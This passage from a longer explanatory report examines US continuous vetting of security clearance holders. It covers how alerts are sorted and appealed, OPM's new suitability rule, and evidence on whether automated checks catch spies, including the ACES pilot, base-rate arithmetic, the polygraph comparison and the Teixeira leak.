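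For fiscal year 2025, DCSA planned a narrower focus on investigations where there was already a sign of trouble and on groups it considered high-risk. It is unclear how far DCSA carried out this plan in 2025 and 2026, and a tender is weak evidence of what investigators do. There is no good evidence that DCSA continuously scans the public posts of everyone with a clearance, but an alert from another source could lead to an investigation in which officials read a person's posts.

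### Work computers and private life

Continuous vetting mainly checks records from outside the workplace. Agencies monitor what people do with government computers and files under separate insider threat programmes. In October 2011, President Obama ordered every agency with a classified network to set up such a programme to detect employees who might leak secrets or do other harm.

This monitoring can be extensive. According to its login page, users of the National Background Investigation Services, a government system, consent to the interception of their communications and the search of stored data for purposes that include misconduct investigations, law enforcement and counterintelligence. Personal messages sent over a work system are therefore not private.

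The two schemes overlap more than this division suggests. *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation*, a post by ClearedJobs.Net, lists user activity monitoring among the checks that an agency may add to the automated ones. However, DCSA (2025) says its vetting complements the insider threat work of the agency that granted the clearance, which suggests that vetting and insider threat work remain separate tasks.

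Information can pass between continuous vetting and insider threat programs. Agencies may use their copies of background investigation files for insider threat and counterintelligence work, according to DCSA's *Decentralized Copies*. Biometric Update reports that the Pentagon is also developing a platform to combine insider threat data with continuous vetting alerts. The same officials may therefore see the results of both kinds of monitoring.

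None of the seven categories covers medical records, private messages on personal devices, phone calls or conversations at home. Vetting files can still contain medical information. *DUSDI 02 DoD*, the Defense Department's privacy notice for those files, lists mental health history and records of drug and alcohol use, along with information from tax returns. The medical details probably come from questionnaires, interviews and records the person has agreed to release, since there is no automated medical check. Making an appointment with a therapist would not in itself set off an alert.

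### Artificial intelligence and eye-movement tests

In June 2026, a DCSA official said the agency was trying to use artificial intelligence in background checks. The aim is for software to make "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

The "months to hours" in the headline probably refers to particular tasks, since a first Top Secret clearance still took months on average in late 2025. The official also described an attempt, which does not establish that AI now decides whether anyone keeps a clearance.

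DCSA's research on eye movements is further from everyday use. Its National Center for Credibility Assessment has studied EyeDetect, a commercial product that measures a person's pupils and eye movements while they answer questions on a screen. Software turns the measurements into a score supposed to show whether the person is telling the truth.

By 2022, the research was under way at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where tests on people in specialised training gave mixed results, according to Biometric Update. The centre then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a scoring algorithm that the government would own. Congress added $3 million in fiscal year 2023, and researchers from the University of Maryland and Texas A&M University later ran field trials. A DCSA spokesperson confirmed that the agency was evaluating such products because Congress required it to.

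Budget documents for fiscal year 2026 still mention collecting EyeDetect data but list no new money for it. In 2025, DCSA moved nearly $8 million from the research account that had funded the project to the account for its insider threat platform. The transfer could mean that eye-movement testing is becoming part of the vetting system, as Biometric Update infers, but it could equally mean that the project is winding down.

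The site also connects the research to Green's remark that continuous vetting would use a biometric data source in the future. She was talking about criminal records, so she most likely meant the fingerprints in Rap Back. As of 2025, no Security Executive Agent directive authorised officials to use eye-movement scores as evidence in clearance decisions.

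## What happens after an alert?

When an automated check finds a record, officials have to check whether it belongs to the right person and whether it matters. DCSA describes four steps: alert, assessment, investigation and determination. Most alerts probably end with the assessment, but a case that needs a full investigation can take about a year.

| Stage | Who decides | What the person usually hears |
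|---|---|---|
| Identity match and validity check | Analysts at DCSA or the person's agency | Nothing |
| Comparison with earlier reports, and triage | The same analysts | Nothing, if the matter is minor |
| Request for information | Vetting officials | What they want explained |
| Further investigation | An investigator gathers facts but does not decide | Often a request for an interview |
| Decision | An adjudicator | A written notice if the result is a warning, a suspension or a proposal to revoke |

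### Sorting the alerts

An analyst first compares the record that triggered the alert with the person's file. If the record shows a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, the analyst closes the alert. A correct match may also need no follow-up, for instance if the record is of a lawsuit that a court has already dismissed.

The analyst then checks whether the clearance holder or someone else has already reported the event. The Performance Accountability Council counts alerts about previously reported events separately from those that give officials new information. An earlier report won't end a serious case, but it gives the analyst an explanation to check.

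Agencies also sort alerts by seriousness. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in its latest reported quarter, according to Jamison, and rated 92% of them low risk, 6% medium and 2% high. Reviews took 13 days on average. DCSA checks far more people but has always recorded fewer than 180,000 alerts a quarter, so the two agencies probably count different things as alerts. The 13-day average is therefore a weak guide to how long a DCSA review takes.

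### Questions and further investigation

If the record leaves something unexplained, officials ask the person to explain it and provide documents, such as a court order or a repayment plan. This may be the first the person hears of the alert. Refusing to answer normally leads to an unfavourable decision.

A contractor's security officer can help with the request, but doesn't always know about it. According to ClearanceJobs, a contractor representative complained at a September 2026 meeting that DCSA seemed to be contacting some employees directly and involving the security officer only later. DCSA has trouble reaching some people, often because they have changed employers or left their posts, and security officers frequently have the current contact details.

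Direct contact may become more common. In early 2026, DCSA opened an online portal for people undergoing vetting. Companies worried that they might not learn what their employees reported through it, according to the National Archives' *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026). (NISPPAC is a committee of officials and contractors that advises on security in industry.) DCSA said it would keep working with the companies on the problem.

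When written answers don't settle the matter, an investigator collects more records and may interview the clearance holder and other people. The Energy Department provides the best available figures on how long this takes. An official said at the March meeting that the department now reinvestigates people only when continuous vetting turns up something questionable, though she promised to double-check this.

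In the last three months of 2025, the department reported about 44 of these reinvestigations at the Top Secret level. They took an average of 19 days to start, 184 to investigate and 150 to adjudicate, or nearly a year. A first clearance at the same level took an average of 141 days. Both averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

### Closure, warning, suspension or revocation

The adjudicator weighs the results under the thirteen guidelines and can close the case, let the person keep the clearance with a warning or conditions, or propose to revoke it.

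Few vetting cases end in refusal or revocation. Perry Russell-Hunter directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which hears contractors' cases. He told the March meeting that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations had a favourable outcome. But many of those cases involved no problem, so people whose cases began with a serious alert probably do worse.

Officials can suspend a clearance before establishing the facts if they think the risk is too great to wait. The person must then stop working with classified information. Russell-Hunter said suspensions were very rare among the contractors who come before his office. An agency can also keep someone out of a particular programme without suspending the clearance, because it controls that access separately.

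To revoke a contractor's clearance, the government first sends a statement of reasons, which lists the allegations and the guidelines they fall under. DOHA's lawyers check the draft before it goes out, and they finish 95% of these reviews in under 45 days. In 2025, they rejected 90 drafts that officials had considered ready to send, because they found them factually or legally wrong. Russell-Hunter gave the total number of drafts as both "over 1,100" and 1,024, so the rejection rate was 8% or 9%.

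### Three routes of appeal

Contractors' staff have the strongest right to a hearing. Until 1959, they could lose a clearance without seeing the evidence or questioning their accusers. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Greene v. McElroy*, and President Eisenhower ordered a new procedure in 1960.

Under the Defense Department's rules for industry, the person has 20 days to answer the statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at DOHA, which is independent of DCSA. Both sides can call and cross-examine witnesses, and the person may bring a lawyer. The government must produce evidence for any allegation the person disputes. The person must then persuade the judge that keeping the clearance is clearly consistent with the national interest. The losing side can appeal to a three-member board, which looks for errors in the judge's decision and accepts no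 new evidence.

The department's civilians and service members can also answer a statement of reasons, but they normally get a hearing only after DCSA has decided to revoke their clearance. They can then appear before a DOHA judge, who makes a recommendation to an appeals board. In the negotiations over the 2024 defence bill, Congress urged the department to give them the same protection as contractors. Russell-Hunter said in March 2026 that he thought this was about to happen, according to the National Archives transcript.

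Other federal agencies follow Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995. It gives their employees a written explanation, a chance to reply and appear in person, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people chosen by the agency head. Intelligence agencies run their own appeals, including for many of their contractors.

The Energy Department uses the same procedure for its employees and its contractors' staff, including scientists at the weapons laboratories. It usually suspends the clearance first. The person then has 20 days to request a hearing before an administrative judge in the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals.

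| | Defence contractors' staff | Defense Department civilians and service members | Energy Department employees and contractors' staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Before revocation | Usually after revocation | Before revocation, but usually after suspension |
| Judge's role | Decides | Recommends | Decides |
| Who decides last | DOHA's appeal board | A personnel security appeals board | A departmental appeal panel |
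| Pay during a suspension | Up to the employer | Civilians can lose it; service members keep it | Up to the employer for contractors' staff; employees can lose it |

A federal agency can suspend a civil servant whose job requires a clearance without pay for as long as the case is open. It normally has to give 30 days' notice and let the employee reply. The employee can appeal the loss of pay to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body, but the board will not examine whether the security concern was justified.

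Contractors' staff lack even that protection. Their employer may give them unclassified work, put them on leave or dismiss them. Although they can get a better hearing than a civil servant, they may lose their job before it takes place.

### An invented case: the tax debt and the holiday

The following case is invented. An engineer at a defence contractor has a Secret clearance. She did freelance work without setting aside money for tax, and now owes the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) $18,000. The IRS has started collection and filed a public notice of a lien, a legal claim on her property. She also spent a week in Turkey without reporting the trip.

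The lien triggers a public records alert, and her flights trigger a travel alert. An analyst confirms that both records are hers and finds that she reported neither event. DCSA asks her to explain them.

The debt falls under guideline F, financial considerations. Under the directive that contains the guidelines, an arrangement with the tax authority counts as mitigation if the person is keeping to it. If the engineer agreed on instalments with the IRS months ago and has paid each one, she has a good chance of keeping her clearance even though she still owes most of the money. An agreement signed the day after DCSA's request would help less, because she would have no record of payments and might seem to be acting only to save her clearance.

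The trip itself may be harmless, since tourism is not a sign of disloyalty under the directive. But the engineer had a duty to report the trip, and failing to do so could raise a concern under guideline E, personal conduct. Officials would want to know whether she forgot or was hiding something.

Suppose she forgot, and she says so at once, supplies her itinerary and names the people she met. She is unlikely to lose her clearance over a single lapse of this kind, and the adjudicator might close the case with a warning.

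Suppose she tells the investigator that she travelled alone and met nobody, but her messages to a colleague later show that she stayed with a friend who works for the Turkish government. She has deliberately misled an investigator about a foreign contact, which is far more serious than the late report. The lie also weakens her defence on the debt, which depends partly on officials believing her account of how it arose.

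The lie is harder for her to fix than the debt, which she can pay off. The directive gives credit for correcting a false statement or omission promptly, before officials confront the person with the facts. Under periodic reinvestigation, she might have had years to come forward about the trip, but under continuous vetting an alert may reach DCSA soon after she lands.

If she receives a statement of reasons, a DOHA judge could find the debt mitigated and still rule against her under guideline E. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is revising the directive, so the result could be different under future rules.

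### Why alerts stay open

An alert can harm contractors' employees even if no one ever proposes to revoke their clearance. According to Jamison, LaToya Coleman of the defence contractor MANTECH told the NISPPAC meeting on 2 September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving into new positions or programmes. These employees may still be working in a cleared job, but they can't join a new programme until DCSA resolves the issue, and they can't appeal because there is no decision to appeal against.

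Contractors also have no reliable estimate of how long the wait will be. Coleman asked DCSA to provide expected processing times and to involve security officers earlier. Tom Giancoli, who runs a personnel security branch at DCSA, said the agency was collecting more data on how it manages and resolves alerts.

The delays probably got worse in the spring of 2026, when the number of DCSA alerts needing further investigation tripled to 27,000. DCSA's total stock of investigations grew from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000, which the Performance Accountability Council blames on these cases and a surge in requests from the military and other agencies. The 18,000 additional alert cases would account for only about a third of that increase, so the other requests probably contributed more.

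The Council does not explain why the alert cases tripled. In the same quarter, DCSA began enrolling contractors in Rap Back, and many more public trust staff joined continuous vetting. Either change could have produced more cases. Contractors have asked whether DCSA can separate the issues that come from Rap Back from the rest, which would help explain the increase.

More investigators would solve only part of the problem. New Top Secret cases for contractors now spend an average of 97 days in investigation and 126 in adjudication, ClearanceJobs reports. For Secret cases, the averages are 59 and 117 days. These figures cover first clearances, but DCSA said in March that its adjudicators were also handling continuous vetting investigations and incident reports. New applicants and people with open alerts are therefore competing for the adjudicators' time.

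### Dismissal without losing the clearance

Since July 2026, the government has also been able to respond to an alert by trying to dismiss a civil servant as unsuitable for federal employment. That finding is separate from eligibility for access to classified information.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has long been able to reject job applicants as unsuitable. But once employees had completed a probationary year, their own agency dealt with misconduct under Chapter 75 of the civil service law, and they could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (Government Executive, 2026). In 2025, President Trump told OPM to create a way to remove employees for misconduct on the job without following Chapter 75.

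OPM published the resulting rule, which amends part 731 of its regulations, on 30 June 2026. According to OPM's *Implementation Guide Final Rule on Suitability and Fitness* (2026), the rule took effect on 30 July and covers the competitive service, which includes most ordinary civil service jobs, as well as career members of the Senior Executive Service. OPM can now make the final decision in such cases. Agencies must refer some of them to OPM but can also take suitability actions themselves. The power to remove employees does not extend to contractors' staff, so it would not affect the engineer in the invented case.

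OPM said in its announcement that the rule gives agencies "additional tools to address risks identified through" continuous vetting and Trusted Workforce 2.0. In *Agencies have a new question to answer about employee misconduct*, Pedersen (2026) also describes the rule as another way to act on misconduct that vetting uncovers, but doubts that agencies are ready to use it.

FEDmanager's *New OPM Rule Makes It Easier to Remove Federal Employees* lists new grounds for finding someone unsuitable, including filing tax returns late, misusing government resources, and refusing to sign or breaking a required non-disclosure agreement. If the invented engineer were a civil servant who had filed her return late, an adjudicator might accept her repayment plan and let her keep her clearance, but her agency could still try to dismiss her for it. OPM says the rule is for serious misconduct, so a single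 late return might not be enough, but it is too early to know how agencies will apply it.

In February 2026, OPM also proposed that employees appeal against suitability actions to OPM instead of the Merit Systems Protection Board. According to the regulation tracker PolicyRisk, OPM would normally decide on the written record but might hold a hearing if the two sides disagreed about important facts. The final version took effect on 2 September. OPM (2026) says it streamlines the way "OPM and agencies resolve challenges", which suggests that it kept the move away from the board. If so, OPM would both propose the dismissal and hear the appeal in cases it began itself.

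Unions led by the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) sued on 24 August in the federal district court for Northern California. The other plaintiffs include the National Federation of Federal Employees and the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers. They are challenging the suitability rule and a second rule on performance appraisals. Wagner (2026) reported in *Unions* that the unions call the changes an end-run around the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. In the complaint, AFGE (2026) argues that OPM is taking over decisions that Congress left to employing agencies. OPM says the rule makes the process more efficient and consistent.

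AFGE's list of lawsuits, updated to 2 October 2026, includes the case as *AFGE v. OPM*. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on any part of it. The suitability rule had been in force for more than three weeks when the unions sued, so agencies can use it unless a court blocks it. A win for the unions would restore the older protections against dismissal but would not change how the government suspends or revokes a clearance.

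## Does continuous vetting find the people it is meant to find?

Officials say continuous vetting finds unreported problems years earlier than a reinvestigation would and helps prevent espionage, leaks and violence. There is decent evidence that it finds unreported problems early, but very little that it prevents serious harm. A check could be good at finding unpaid debts and still miss most spies, because few people in debt are spies and a spy may have no debts.

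### The Army pilot

In late 2013, President Obama gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 120 days to review how the government vets its staff. The best-known evidence for automated checks in OMB's *Suitability and Security Processes Review* (2014) came from an Army trial of software called the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES).

ACES used a person's identifying details or questionnaire answers to search more than 40 government and commercial databases, according to *Past Achievements*, a page from DHRA, a Defense Department personnel agency. It then applied preset rules to the results and reported possible security concerns to the office that decides on clearances. The department first tested ACES in 2005.

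The Army trial covered 3,370 service members, civilian employees and contractors. According to ClearanceJobs' *OPM Releases Security Clearance Reform Report* (2014), 21.7% of them, or about 730 people, had unreported derogatory information, meaning facts that could count against them in a clearance decision. About 3% of the whole group, or roughly 100 people, had problems serious enough for officials to suspend or revoke their clearances.

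This is the best evidence that automated checks find problems people haven't reported. The information arose after each person's last investigation, so without the checks officials would have learned of it only at the next investigation or if someone came forward. It led to a suspension or revocation for about one in seven of the people with new information.

The result combines suspensions with revocations, even though officials can suspend a clearance before they have established the facts. ClearanceJobs doesn't say how the Army chose the 3,370 people. If the Army picked units with known problems or people whose last investigation was long ago, the rate would be higher than for clearance holders in general.

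Supporters of the checks nevertheless applied the result to other clearance holders. Another ClearanceJobs article argued that if the sample was "even marginally reflective" of them, the government had serious vulnerabilities it did not know about. About 5.1 million people had clearances at the time, and 3% of them would be more than 150,000.

Other early trials are less informative. Federal News Network's *A long path ahead on security clearance reform* (2015) reported that the Defense Department had successfully completed its pilot with 100,000 clearance holders, but not how many problems the pilot found. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to test ACES on about 20,000 clearance holders and applicants, but its privacy assessment describing the plan does not include results.

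### What the checks found at full scale

DCSA (2021) told contractors that it had received 44,000 valid alerts in fiscal year 2021, of which 19,000 were actionable. The alerts concerned 16,000 people, and most were about crime or money.

The summary adds that 43% were "not previously known". This most likely means 43% of all valid alerts, because the 19,000 actionable alerts are 43% of the 44,000 valid ones, and the Performance Accountability Council uses "actionable" for alerts about matters that nobody had reported. The other 25,000 or so probably concerned events that the person or someone else had already reported, which suggests that DCSA was still getting a lot of its information through the self-reporting duty.

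It is also unclear whom the figures cover. They seem more likely to cover the Defense Department's whole cleared workforce of about 3.6 million than contractors alone, because the same slide divides alerts among the military services and contractors, with contractors accounting for 21%. The 16,000 people would then be about 0.4% of that workforce. But DCSA presented the figures in an update for contractors, and if all 16,000 were contractors, they made up about 1.6% of the more than 975,000 enrolled.

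Both shares are far below the Army's 21.7%, partly because the Army looked once for everything that had happened since a person's last investigation, which could have been years earlier. DCSA counted alerts from a single year, when it was checking most people against only some of the seven categories of records. The Army pilot is therefore a poor guide to how many problems continuous vetting will find in a normal year.

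The Council has charted DCSA's alerts for each quarter since mid-2022. It comments only that the service "continues to deliver actionable information that was not previously known". The chart doesn't show what happened after the alerts. A rise in alerts would also be hard to interpret, because DCSA has enrolled more people and added data sources over this period.

Homeland Security rated 2% of its more than 500,000 quarterly alerts as high risk, according to Jamison, or about 10,000. The department has roughly a quarter of a million employees, so it handled about two alerts per employee in three months, although some presumably concerned contractors. Many of these alerts must therefore be about routine or repeated events. A "high risk" rating does not mean that officials have confirmed a problem.

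### How many alerts lead to revocation?

The number of revocations would be a better test of whether the alerts matter, but neither DCSA's 2021 summary nor the Council's chart gives it. The closest figure is in DCSA's breakdown of refusals and revocations for contractors, which appears to attribute about 1,150 of them to a category that combines automated alerts with incident reports and other requests. An incident report might come from a company's security officer after an employee admits to an arrest, without any automated check.

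The data are too vague for a useful estimate of the share of contractors with alerts who lost or failed to get a clearance. Suppose every one of these cases began with an alert. If all 16,000 people with alerts were contractors, the share was about 7%. If the 16,000 came from the whole department, contractors might account for only about 3,400 of them, and the share would be about a third. The true share could also be much lower than 7%, since some of the cases came from incident reports.

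Even a reliable revocation rate would need careful interpretation. A low rate might mean that most alerts are trivial, or that the checks catch problems while people can still fix them. For example, an alert about a debt is useful if it leads someone to agree a repayment plan, even though they keep their clearance.

### How much earlier?

DCSA reported that continuous vetting found problems with Secret clearance holders 7 years and 1 month before their next reinvestigation, and with Top Secret clearance holders 2 years and 7 months before theirs. These figures are presumably averages.

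The Top Secret figure is about what we would expect from the reinvestigation schedule alone. If problems occur evenly over the five years between reinvestigations, continuous checks will find them two and a half years earlier on average. For Secret holders, who have a ten-year interval, the expected gain is five years. DCSA's figure is higher, perhaps because many of the people with alerts had received their clearances recently.

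Continuous vetting does find problems sooner, mostly because reinvestigations were so far apart. The time gained is weak evidence of how serious the problems were. DCSA's comparison could also understate the gain, because reinvestigations often ran late. According to ClearanceJobs, the 2014 review found that 22% of people with access to Top Secret compartmented information had out-of-date investigations.

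However, the comparison assumes that officials would have learned nothing until the reinvestigation. The police, a colleague or the clearance holder might have told them much earlier.

### Two cases from DCSA's director

In October 2021, William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, described two successes to reporters, including Inside Defense.

In one case, a criminal record check found an arrest warrant for attempted murder and felonious assault over an incident the day before. The person's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away. DCSA worked with the police, who arrested the person.

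In the other case, DCSA received a terrorism alert in January 2021 about someone it had enrolled three days earlier. Another government agency was investigating the person for possible terrorist activity, including plans to target facilities in the United States. The authorities arrested the person, whose next reinvestigation was not due for another eight years.

These cases show that the checks can work as designed. A security official can quickly learn from an alert that a clearance holder is wanted or under investigation, and can then cut off that person's access. Without the alert, the official might have left a dangerous person in a sensitive job.

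However, in both cases someone else had already discovered the danger. The police had a warrant for one suspect, and another agency was investigating the other. Continuous vetting matched these findings to clearance holders. Lietzau's comparison with the next reinvestigation probably exaggerates the benefit, since an agency that suspected a Defense Department worker of planning an attack would have been unlikely to wait eight years to tell the department.

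Lietzau also chose these cases to illustrate the programme's success, so they can't show how often such alerts occur or how many dangerous people never trigger one.

### Ten spies in a million people

Finding spies is much harder than finding debts, because there are so few of them. Suppose that a million people are under continuous vetting and ten of them are spies. The automated checks flag five of the ten spies and 5% of the whole group. (These numbers are invented.)

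The checks flag 50,000 people, and five of them are spies. The chance that a flagged person is a spy is therefore one in 10,000. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(spy if flagged) = P(flagged if a spy) × P(spy) ÷ P(flagged) = 0.5 × 0.00001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.0001

A flag raises the chance that a person is a spy tenfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. But officials would still have to look into 10,000 people for every spy among the people flagged, and the check would miss the other five spies.

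The numbers are guesses, but the problem remains even if they change a lot:

| Version of the example | People flagged | Spies among them | People flagged for each spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 50,000 | 5 | 10,000 |
| The checks flag all ten spies | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 |
| The checks flag only 1% of people | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 |
| There are 100 spies instead of ten | 50,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

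Now suppose officials are looking for serious unreported debts and arrests instead. If 40,000 of the million people have such a problem and the checks find 30,000 of them, then 60% of the 50,000 flags are correct, compared with 0.01% when the same checks produce the same number of flags in a search for spies.

Repeating the checks doesn't solve the problem. If each person had an independent 5% chance of a flag every year, about 40% would get at least one within ten years, but a spy who pays their bills, reports their trips and avoids arrest might never get one.

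### The comparison with polygraphs

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, made a similar calculation for polygraph tests in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003). The committee imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of whom were spies, which makes spies a hundred times as common as in the example above. It also assumed a more accurate test than it thought polygraphs could be.

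| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

A polygraph test set to catch most spies would put about 200 loyal employees under suspicion for each spy it caught, but setting it to avoid false alarms would let eight in ten spies through. The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

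The base rate, the share of people in the group who are spies, matters more here than the accuracy of the test. The committee also considered 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. With the same assumed accuracy, 83% to 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on how the examiners set the test. The National Research Council noted that these calculations apply to any screening method of similar accuracy.

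The true share of spies is unknown but probably tiny. The committee noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among the perhaps 100,000 agents it had employed in its history. There may have been others the FBI didn't catch.

One clear advantage of continuous vetting over a polygraph is that investigators can check its alerts. The committee pointed out that doctors often use imperfect screening tests because a better test can check the positive results, but polygraphs have no such follow-up test. An investigator who gets an alert about a debt can use court and bank records to establish whether the debt exists. But confirming the debt may not reveal whether the person is a spy, since a spy with a real debt and a credible repayment plan could satisfy the adjudicator.

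The committee thought that polygraph screening probably deterred some security violations because people believed the test worked, whether or not it did. Continuous vetting could have a similar effect, which alert counts would not measure. The committee also warned that too much confidence in polygraphs could lead officials to relax other security measures, including periodic reinvestigations. Continuous vetting carries a similar risk, since the government has already used it to replace reinvestigations and the routine interviews that came with them.

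### The Teixeira leak

In April 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who had shared classified documents on Discord, a chat platform. He maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit and had held a Top Secret clearance since 2021. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Teixeira was probably under continuous vetting while he was leaking, since DCSA had by then enrolled the Defense Department's cleared workforce. But the clearest warning signs came from his workplace. According to memos that prosecutors filed in court, a member of his unit saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022, and his superiors told him to stop. At a briefing in October, he asked detailed questions that suggested he was still reading material he didn't need for his job. In January 2023, someone saw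 him looking at such material again.

The Air Force Inspector General's report on the leak, published that December, found that several people in the unit knew about some of this behaviour, and that a few who knew more deliberately failed to report all of it because they feared that security officials would overreact. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

Other warning signs predated Teixeira's clearance. His school suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons, and local police at first refused him a firearms licence. The first background investigation was the time to consider these events. There is no publicly known arrest or serious debt from the period of the leak that an automated check could have found.

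The automated checks did not cover what Teixeira read on the classified network or posted in a private chat group. Monitoring the network or a full report from his colleagues had a better chance of catching him. The old system of reinvestigations would probably have failed too, because his first one would have come around 2026, three years after his arrest.

Before the Navy Yard shooting, by contrast, police records did contain warning signs, although security officials might still have let Aaron Alexis keep his clearance. Two cases are too few to show how often warning signs appear in records and how often only colleagues see them. But the Teixeira case shows that a serious leak can happen without producing any of the records that continuous vetting checks.

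### The missing official data

Better data could settle some of these questions. GAO's December 2025 audit, which found errors in agencies' counts of clearance holders, also covered continuous vetting. It used data that seven agencies, including DCSA and the Energy Department, had sent to ODNI for the third quarter of fiscal year 2024. The sample does not represent every agency, but these seven are responsible for data on more than 90% of clearance holders.

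GAO reported in its summary that 86% of the continuous vetting data were inaccurate or incomplete. Its detailed results show problems with 12 of 13 statistics, or 92%, perhaps because the summary counts a fourteenth that GAO couldn't check. Agencies had failed to supply complete data for ten of the 12, and the other two contained errors.

The two measures of continuous vetting that GAO examined were the average time agencies took to decide on alerts that needed investigation and the average time they took to remove someone's access after a valid alert that suggested an imminent threat. GAO did not test whether alerts belonged to the right people or led to the right decisions, so its finding does not mean that 86% of alerts are wrong.

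The time it takes to remove access is particularly important for preventing harm, because an alert about a violent employee is of little use if that person can still enter the building a month later. DCSA runs the largest continuous vetting service but did not report this time, because its IT systems do not record it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how fast DCSA removes access in its most urgent cases.

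Other errors came from misapplied definitions. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, reported 839 decisions on Top Secret clearances for contractors, but its own records showed 142. It had counted decisions from continuous vetting in a category meant for first investigations and reinvestigations.

ODNI officials told GAO that the only progress they measured with the data was in speed. GAO said their overall goal, "to establish and maintain a trusted workforce", was too broad to measure. ODNI could meet its speed targets without learning whether continuous vetting prevents leaks. GAO recommended that ODNI check the data more carefully and set clearer goals. ODNI neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, but said it lacked the infrastructure and expertise to audit data.

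### What agencies and contractors think

Agencies that use continuous vetting generally like it. In a separate survey from September 2024, at least 31 of 45 agencies told GAO that continuous vetting, the FBI's Rap Back service or ODNI's automated checks had helped them reduce risk, save money, work more efficiently or improve in other ways. Many valued having up-to-date information about their staff.

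GAO also asked whether Trusted Workforce 2.0 had changed their ability to manage risk when bringing in new staff. Contractors were less positive than agencies:

| Answer | Agencies | Contractors (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat better | 51% | 22% |
| No change | 27% | 45% |
| Worse | 9% | 8% |
| No basis to judge | 13% | 25% |

These answers are weak evidence about whether the checks find dangerous people, because they are opinions and the question was about new staff and the whole reform. An agency might reasonably say that risk management had improved because it could hire people faster or see that a transferring employee was already under continuous vetting.

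Contractors may also know less about how well the alerts work. An estimated 35% said they had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations that followed an alert. A company that learns of an alert but not its outcome can't easily tell whether the check found a real threat or something minor, such as an old debt.

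## What law permits the checks, and what protects the person checked?

The government can run the checks partly because clearance holders sign releases and partly because Congress has ordered agencies to carry them out. The Constitution probably allows most of the checks. Clearance holders have some protections, but the executive branch wrote many of these, and courts rarely overturn a clearance decision.

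### What people agree to

Applicants sign releases with the SF-86, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016). The broadest release covers "any information relating to my activities" and applies to ongoing checks as well as the first investigation. It also lets record holders disclose information they had agreed to keep private. *Standard Form 85P*, the questionnaire for public trust positions, has the same clause.

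The release covers public social media posts, but people don't have to hand over passwords or log in to private accounts. Banks, hospitals and doctors may ask for a separate release before they disclose anything.

The release has no fixed end date and no procedure for withdrawing it. It lasts as long as the person holds a sensitive position or needs eligibility for access to classified information. The version in the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2010) lasted only while the person worked in a sensitive position that required such eligibility. Clearance holders also sign new releases when they complete the questionnaire every five years, according to ClearanceJobs' *You Still Have to Complete a New SF-86 Every Five Years* (2023).

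ODNI told clearance holders in its *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) that they could opt out of the automated checks, but that their agency would then be unable to revalidate their eligibility. Opting out therefore means giving up the clearance sooner or later. A credit freeze, a common precaution against identity theft, can also count against someone who doesn't lift it when investigators ask.

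### What the statutes add

In December 2015, Congress passed the main law behind the automated checks, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Enhanced Personnel Security Programs*. It requires agencies to check every clearance holder at least twice every five years, at random or irregular times, unless the agency already checks more often. The law sets no maximum, so agencies may check daily. Before the first review, they must tell people what they have to report and then wait 120 days.

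The law lets agencies check social media and any other source the Director of National Intelligence chooses, in addition to the kinds of records they already check. Agencies may look for signs of a "change in ideology" as well as more familiar concerns such as vulnerability to blackmail. Congress meant these reviews to supplement reinvestigations, but a later law requires the Security Executive Agent to justify to Congress why any group should still be reinvestigated at regular intervals.

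Other laws cover particular kinds of record. The U.S. Code's *Access to Criminal History Records For National Security and Other Purposes* covers criminal records, including those that a state has sealed but that state and local criminal justice agencies can still use for background checks. For credit reports, the government relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets employers obtain a report with the person's written permission. The SF-86 includes a separate release giving this permission.

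The automated financial check uses reports that banks already file under the Bank Secrecy Act. Investigators can request the account records themselves under section 3162 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, but they need a specific reason, such as unexplained wealth or signs that the person is passing secrets to a foreign power. The bank then has 30 days to provide the records, though a court can review the request. The investigating agency can share the records with the person's employing agency and with the Justice Department for law enforcement or counterintelligence. It can share them with other federal agencies only if they are clearly relevant to those agencies' work.

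Section 3162a, which Congress added in 2019, lets the Director of National Intelligence "define and set standards for continuous vetting". It doesn't specify which data sources to search or how often, so officials can add a source or search more often without asking Congress, as long as another law or the person's consent gives them access to the data.

### NASA v. Nelson

The closest constitutional precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson* (2011). The 28 people who sued were contract staff in non-sensitive jobs at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which NASA owns and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs. Many had worked there for decades without a government background check. In 2007, managers told staff that anyone who didn't complete one by October would lose access to the laboratory and could lose their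 job.

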